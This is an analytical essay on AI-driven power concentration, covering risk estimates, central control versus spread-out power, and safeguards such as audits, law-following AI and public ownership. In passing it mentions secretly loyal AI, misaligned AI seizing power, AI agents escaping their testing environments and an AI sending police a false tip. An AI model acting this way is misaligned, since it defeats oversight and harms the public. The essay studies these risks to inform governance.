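
When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, power centralisation was also the second most common choice, picked by about 24%, after weapons and cyberattacks. The experts thus took it about as seriously as misalignment, although they didn't all rate the same risks, and the differences between the top rows of the table are too small to mean much.

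The study's 18% figure is for any concentration of power and resources due to AI that leads to unfairly distributed benefits and more inequality. A world in which software companies became much richer and everyone else fell behind would count, even if it still had free elections and independent courts. This definition is far broader than extreme concentration of power, so the 18% is not an estimate of how likely that is.

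The threshold for catastrophe is also broad. It covers more than a million deaths, authoritarian lock-in or the global collapse of democracy, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is what the world economy produces in about seven hours. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths. We can't tell how much of the 18% came from people who were imagining an expensive monopoly rather than a dictatorship.

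The panel may also have been more worried than other experts. Some people nominated themselves, and of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, only 163 completed the survey. Experts on a danger also often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) do. Saeri and colleagues say their results broadly agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but this is a loose standard, by which an estimate of 2% would agree with one of 18%.

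The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation. This interval shows how much the average estimate might have varied with a different group of similar experts. It doesn't mean that the true probability is very likely to be in that range, because such experts could all be wrong in the same direction. Their estimates also can't be checked against a past case, because AI has never concentrated power on this scale.

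The wording of a question can also shift forecasts by decades. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that it would automate all human occupations by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by how the questions were worded.

### An estimate of 23%

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post published on 26 November and linked to Forethought's newsletter, gives a much narrower estimate. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

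Most of this risk involves heads of government. One of the two largest routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. Its ruler already faces few checks at home, so the remaining obstacle is other countries. The other is the head of a democratic government joining forces with a leading AI company, which combines legal command of the army with the best AI. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%. According to nonplus, the biggest obstacle for such a leader is the government at home, which can watch the company's power grow and step in.

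That reasoning fits the history of coups and companies, but it depends on the government noticing in time and still being able to act. The 8% figure could be too low if the government already relied on the company's AI for its own defence, or too high if governments tend to nationalise such companies early.

These numbers have wide ranges. They combine nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are themselves more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts can expose a bad assumption, but multiplying the parts makes small errors grow. Few people can reliably tell a 60% chance from an 80% chance of something that has never happened. Yet if a route needed four steps, its overall chance would be 13% at 60% a step and 41% at 80% a step.

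The 23% is also conditional, so the overall probability is 23% multiplied by the chance that superintelligence arrives this century and the chance that alignment succeeds if it arrives.

| Chance of superintelligence this century | Chance that alignment succeeds | Overall chance from these cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 19% |
| 80% | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% |

These totals leave out cases in which a small group takes control without superintelligence, or with AI that isn't fully aligned. A dictator whose AI later acted against him would belong in the second category.

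It would be a mistake to set the 18% beside the 23% and conclude that two independent methods roughly agree. The figures answer different questions:

| | Saeri and colleagues | nonplus |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | AI-driven concentration of power causes catastrophic harm | Fewer than 25 people control the future |
| When | By late 2030 | No end date, but superintelligence arrives this century |
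| Assumptions | No new safeguards against AI risks | Superintelligence and solved alignment |
| Must people suffer harm? | Yes | No |
| Who estimated it | A panel of experts | One author |

If an AI company drove its competitors out of business in 2028 and cost them $150 billion, that could count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study, even though it would not involve 25 people ruling the world. If ten well-meaning people took permanent control in 2060 and treated everyone generously, that would count towards the 23% but not the 18%, because it would happen thirty years too late and might not cause any harm that the experts were asked to rate.

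## What would keep power spread out, and would that make other dangers worse?

Ten kind rulers who controlled all advanced AI could at least stop everyone else from using it to build weapons. If power stays spread out, nobody may be able to do that. Some people therefore think central control would be safer, and anyone who wants to keep power spread out needs to answer them.

### The case for central control

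In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks only luck has kept humanity from drawing a black ball.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Scientists would have kept rediscovering the method, and governments could not have confiscated all the world's glass. Eventually people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

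Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic" condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes that nearly everyone opposes, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

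Ordinary policing would not be enough against a black ball. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and easily could, there would be 8,300 such people. Even if police stopped 99.9% of them, about eight would get through. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die, so the police would have to catch them while they were preparing. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts human officers. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. Other weapons would give an advantage to whichever country attacked first. Watching citizens wouldn't help with those, so Bostrom considers a global authority strong enough to disarm every state.

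A similar argument applies to AI companies. A company that fears its rivals has reason to cut safety testing short, and if it stops to be careful, the others may not. Training runs are easy to hide, and "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026). A single project could take its time, and it might also be easier to protect, since spies would have fewer places to steal a dangerous model from.

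People have proposed both national and international versions. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, preferred an international network of laboratories that would study safe AI and defences against AI that escapes human control. A network would need more coordination than a single laboratory, but no single government could take it all over by seizing one building.

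### What a single project would remove

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging the West's projects would probably do more harm than good. Rival companies have the expertise to notice one another's misconduct and a motive to expose it. They also have to sell good products to stay in business, whereas a single project could keep its best AI for itself. Fewer outside experts would be able to find a loyalty hidden in that project's systems, and it would probably work very closely with the US president.

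The benefits of merging AI projects might also be smaller than they look. Governments could slow a race between companies by regulating them, and companies sometimes compete to be safer. A merged American project would have more computing capacity, but it could prompt China to merge its own projects and spy harder. It might also be harder to guard if it had more staff and buildings than the separate companies would have had.

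Careful design could reduce the danger. For example, a government could restrict the project to the most expensive stage of training and let private companies adapt and sell the models. It could also forbid the project from lobbying politicians or buying newspapers. But these rules would be easier to reverse than competition, and Forethought asks what would make a very powerful project obey them.

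People would have reason to fight for control of a single project, because whoever took it over would have no rival at home. Somebody who took over one of five equal companies would still face the other four. Foreign governments might also attack the project before it finished. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having planned it. The rules for appointing its board would then matter as much as a constitution, even if the people who wrote them had only a research laboratory in mind.

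Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that his hypothesis is false. He also warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because if a bad ideology captured it, the government might never allow an alternative. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

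The hypothesis gives a good reason to control specific dangerous technologies, but a much weaker reason to put all advanced AI under one authority. Bostrom himself describes narrower controls, such as background checks for some laboratory staff, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs the machines. Controlling DNA synthesis lets a government stop people from making viruses, while controlling all advanced AI would also let it decide who gets good lawyers, software and weapons. If AI made mass murder easy in a way that narrow controls couldn't prevent, the case for central control would be much stronger.

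Most ways of keeping power spread out don't require giving everyone dangerous AI. They limit what the people in charge can do with it.

### AI that obeys the law

Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to build models that obey the law even when the company orders otherwise. Companies would also need internal controls that stop the chief executive from secretly training a model to do something else. These measures would make it harder for a president to stage a coup with openly loyal robots, or a company leader with secretly loyal ones. Legislators would have to pass the requirement, armies would have to write it into their contracts, and someone independent would have to check that companies complied.

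The law is often unclear when it matters most. Suppose a president orders automated troops to surround the legislature because of a terrorist threat. A judge declares the order illegal, and the president's lawyers reply that the judge has no authority over military operations. The machines could obey the president, obey the judge or do nothing until a higher court decides. Doing nothing will usually be safest, because a coup requires action. But if the threat is real, people could die while the court deliberates. Machines that fought the president to defend the constitution would be deciding who governs, and misaligned AI could seize power while claiming to defend the constitution.

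Leaders can also change the law. In 1933 the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, and machines that obeyed the law would have obeyed the cabinet. This measure therefore protects democracies better against sudden coups than against slow ones. In a country that is already a dictatorship, it would only make bad laws easier to enforce.

Some companies have published principles that go beyond obeying the law. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, tells Claude not to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. It says that such seizures have needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that Claude should refuse to help, as those people could. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the people gaining it are using a fair process, are accountable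 and are acting openly. These criteria could apply to a leader who has rewritten the law, but they leave a lot to Claude's judgment.

OpenAI puts more weight on what people want from the model. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), its models should above all be faithful to human intent, within firm limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. Human agency is another of the document's five values. Both companies write these rules themselves and can change them. Anthropic's constitution also doesn't fully apply to some models it trains for specialised uses.

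Publishing the rules is still useful. An engineer who discovered that a new model was learning to favour the chief executive could show colleagues and journalists that this broke a public promise. But a model with good principles can behave badly. In Hall's tests, Claude refused every direct request for help with repression, yet it fixed bugs in software that scored citizens on their behaviour.

### Auditors and suppliers

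Hidden loyalties are dangerous because buyers can't see them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for such loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Buying an army's machines from several suppliers raises the chance that at least one supplier is disloyal. Suppose each supplier independently has a 5% chance of secretly making its machines loyal to someone else. If one company equips the whole army, there is a 5% chance that somebody secretly controls all of it. If three companies equip a third each, the chance that all three are disloyal falls to 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to 14%. Splitting the contract therefore helps only if a plotter needs most of the army. Davidson has suggested that 10% of a force might be enough if the rest did nothing, so the loyal machines would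 also need orders to stop the disloyal ones.

Auditors need access that a company might not want to give. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing, auditing, and outside evaluators who would work inside each company with access like that of employees. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026), the company has already voluntarily let in some evaluators, including six staff members from METR, a non-profit that tests AI. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Without a law, though, it could presumably end the arrangement.

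The government also has power over the auditors. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law, is investigating METR, OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their testing environments, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The investigation may be entirely reasonable, since the escapes were serious, but a government could also use one to frighten an auditor who had found something embarrassing.

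Money can compromise auditors too. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. It approved Enron's accounts until shortly before the company collapsed in 2001. Auditors of AI companies would be more independent if a public fund paid them and the companies couldn't choose them. The auditors would also need to see records of what senior staff asked the models to do, because even a perfectly honest model can help its owner plan a coup if it has no rule against doing so.

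### Who gets the best models?

Cotra also proposes that companies offer for sale any model they use internally. Plotters inside a company would then lose exclusive access to its best AI, and rival companies, courts and journalists could buy the same help. An independent inspector would have to check that the company wasn't hiding a better model.

Of all the measures, this one conflicts most directly with Bostrom's worry. A model that excels at finding weaknesses in software is useful both to hospitals and to people who want to shut hospitals down. For this reason, Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to a few vetted organisations, as Channels TV reported. On 30 November 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also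 delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

Delaying training slows Anthropic's progress and gives competitors time to catch up, but a company that pauses releases can keep using the models it holds back. Its staff and chosen partners then have abilities that nobody else has, and outsiders know less about what AI can do. Amodei promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. The evaluators can report what they see, but they can't order Anthropic to release a model or to stop using one. The risk of being overtaken by rivals is probably a stronger check on Anthropic at the moment.

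Anthropic's reasons for pausing seem sound, and its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The problem is that one company decides when to stop, for how long, and who gets access in the meantime. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in response to earlier pauses that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

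Amodei's proposed law would slow all the leading American companies by setting a speed limit to stop AI from taking over the whole process of improving AI. This would make it harder to turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. The law would have to apply to secret government projects too, or it would hold back companies while the army raced ahead. It would also work only as long as China did something similar or stayed behind. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he wants both talks with China and continued limits on the chips it can buy.

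A compromise would be to give restricted models to people whose job is to check the powerful. Courts, legislators from every party, auditors and allied governments could get access on the same day as a company's own staff, under the same security rules. This would let them prepare defences without giving everyone the chance to misuse the model. But whoever wrote the access list would have a good deal of power, so the law should set the criteria and allow excluded groups to appeal.

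### Weaknesses in encryption

The best recent case for secrecy comes from research into breaking encryption. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. On 5 December 2026 the companies said that this posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it isn't clear whether all of them did. Three days later the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

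A temporary restriction on publishing the details is sensible, because releasing them at once would mainly help thieves and spies, while banks and hospitals need time to replace their software. The NSA has publicly warned organisations to upgrade and told them how, which will make the secret less valuable.

But the NSA also breaks codes, and until everyone has upgraded, knowing the weaknesses could help it read messages whose senders think they are safe. Congressional committees and a special court oversee the agency, mostly in secret, and the public can't check either of them. The NSA has misjudged the risk of keeping such a secret before. For about five years it used a flaw in Microsoft Windows without telling Microsoft. Hackers then published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and in May 2017 other attackers used that tool in an attack that disrupted about a third of the hospital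 trusts in England.

VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He thinks this is smart government, and the NSA probably has better experts for the job than any other agency. But outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had annoyed the president. The government could keep the technical details secret and still publish how many models it has blocked. It could also give its reasons to legislators from both parties and set a date for making the remaining information public.

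### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The government's public approach is much gentler. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed the "morally binding" accord at the White House in September 2026, while Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. Stan reports that the one-page document sets no timetable. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

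The accord is a weak check on the companies. Two of the largest could refuse to sign it, and those that did sign risk only embarrassment if they break it. It could still do some good if boards take their new duties seriously, or if Congress later copies its commitments into law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

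In October Trump appointed four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, such as consumers and religious organisations. The four are the heads of American intelligence, the FTC and the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief of technology. The Force has no budget and no authority from Congress, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

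The Force has no legal powers, but it can already put pressure on companies. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, the Force announced that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). The rule is a good one. A company that disagreed could ask which law required it to obey, but OpenAI and Anthropic might hesitate because Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, helps lead the Force and is also in charge of the investigation into them.

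So the arrangement leaves the companies free of most formal rules and gives the president informal influence over them. Congress could improve it by passing a law creating an AI regulator with its own budget, written powers, public reports and a right for companies to appeal to the courts. This regulator could punish companies more severely than the Force can, but a president would find it harder to use to reward friends and punish enemies.

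### AI for legislatures and courts

Elected leaders who take power slowly benefit when other institutions don't notice or understand what they are doing. AI could help a legislature read every emergency decree, compare military contracts or find a clause that lets the president change an automated army's instructions without anyone else's approval. It could also help courts handle urgent cases faster. Legislators would mostly have to fund this themselves, because a president who wants fewer checks has no reason to.

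Congress hasn't always wanted expert advice. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology for more than twenty years. Closing the office saved about $22 million a year. Better advice also doesn't help if the majority belongs to the president's party and doesn't want to hear it.

The tools would need to be independent. If Congress used the same AI service as the White House, a supplier under pressure could slant the answers or reveal the questions. Legislatures and courts could run open-weight models on their own computers, although these models would be somewhat less capable than the best closed ones. Their staff would also have to check the results. In 2025, two American federal judges admitted that members of their staff had used AI to draft rulings that contained serious errors.

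### Shares for the public

Public ownership could slow the concentration of wealth, since people would get income from AI even if nobody needed their work. Hale (2026) reports in *'It would make 'em rich'* that Trump was already exploring a government stake in American AI companies in June 2026. VandeHei and Allen describe three competing plans that would each put different people in charge of the money.

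| Who proposed it | What they would give | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5% of its shares, to a public benefit fund | The people who run the fund |
| Elon Musk | One SpaceX share for every American child | The children's families, presumably |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI | 5% of OpenAI, to a national investment fund | The government, probably after Congress approves |

The amounts would be modest unless the companies grew enormously. At a valuation of $2 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $100 billion, or about $300 per American. If the stake paid out 4% a year, each person would get $12. To pay everyone $10,000 a year on the same terms, the company would have to be worth about $1,700 trillion, roughly 13 times the world's annual output. Replacing people's wages would take a much larger stake or a tax on the whole economy.

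Owning a share also doesn't guarantee a say in decisions. Seventy million children with one share each could not easily act together against a large shareholder. The trustees of a company's own fund could choose worthwhile projects, but the public couldn't vote the trustees out.

A government stake would give officials some influence over the company, and voters some influence through those officials. But the government would also make money when the company grew, so it would have less reason to break up a monopoly or delay a dangerous model. The president might even pressure the company's competitors. Shares without voting rights would reduce the temptation to interfere, but the government would still profit from the company's growth. Norway handles a similar problem by having its central bank manage the national oil fund under rules set by parliament and publish everything the fund owns.

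Altman's plan resembles Alaska's oil fund, which pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker halved the payment to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Two years later Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election, and a candidate who had promised to restore the full amount won. Alaskans could punish a governor for the cut because they still had elections, which people under an unchecked ruler would not have.

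### Bargaining over data

Workers lose bargaining power when companies stop needing their labour, but AI companies may still need what people write, record and discover. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users should bargain together over this information.

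Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Most of the profit then goes to whoever can collect and process the most information, and producers have less reason to create more. Vincent and colleagues fear that, in the extreme case, a few companies or even one could end up with nearly all the money, information and market power. A large association could prevent this by withholding its members' data until a company agreed to terms. These could include payment, limits on what the company uses the AI for, and a duty to report those uses.

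Producers would have to organise and stop companies from simply taking their work from the internet. Governments would have to clarify that producers' associations don't break competition law, since sellers who agree on prices often do. Researchers could help by working out how much each set of data improves a model. Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because AI companies have so much political influence. They also doubt that open models would be enough, because people still need capital to profit from them.

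This can work for a well-organised group. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. But the data of a single blogger or chatbot user is much easier to replace.

Companies also already have copies of much human writing. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated copies. But the judge had ruled that training on books the company had bought was legal, so it might need to buy only one copy of each. AI that learns from experiments, computer-checked proofs and other AI could need less new human data over time. If so, this measure would be most useful early on, when people could use their bargaining power to win lasting legal rights. High data prices could also hurt small AI companies more than large ones, leaving fewer competitors.

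### How these efforts could backfire

Many of these measures shift power between governments and companies, and it isn't always obvious which side needs restraining. A government that can block models, inspect laboratories and choose which companies may operate can stop a reckless chief executive, but a president who wanted to rule without checks could use the same powers to make every company obey him. If companies are protected from the government, however, a company that nobody can overrule might use its best AI to become more powerful than the state.

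By nonplus's estimates, heads of government account for most of the danger, but governments are also the main obstacle to a takeover by a company. If that is right, strengthening only one side would be a mistake, and it would be better to require more than one institution to agree. For example, changing the instructions of military AI could require approval from the defence department, a court and a legislative committee that includes the opposition. Because this would slow an army down, it should apply to the AI's basic rules and not to each order in battle. Supporters of any new power can test it by asking whether they would still want it if the politician they like least were about to inherit it.

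Measures against coups can also make other dangers worse. Cotra points out that more competition between developers leaves each less time for alignment. AI that refuses its operators' orders may be harder to correct if its own judgment is bad. Expensive safety rules could drive out small companies, leaving a few large ones with a strong incentive to stay friendly with the regulator. These trade-offs favour measures that help against several dangers at once, such as audits for hidden goals.

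Warning people about concentrated power is risky too. If politicians come to believe that whoever controls the best AI will rule the world, some will try to get it first, and others will do the same to stop them. All of them may sincerely believe that their rivals would be worse.

Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt, warning that Germany might build one. Their letter helped start the American effort that became the Manhattan Project. Germany never came close to having a bomb, but most of the project's scientists kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Szilard tried and failed to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japanese cities. The Soviet Union, whose spies had followed the project closely, tested its own bomb in 1949.
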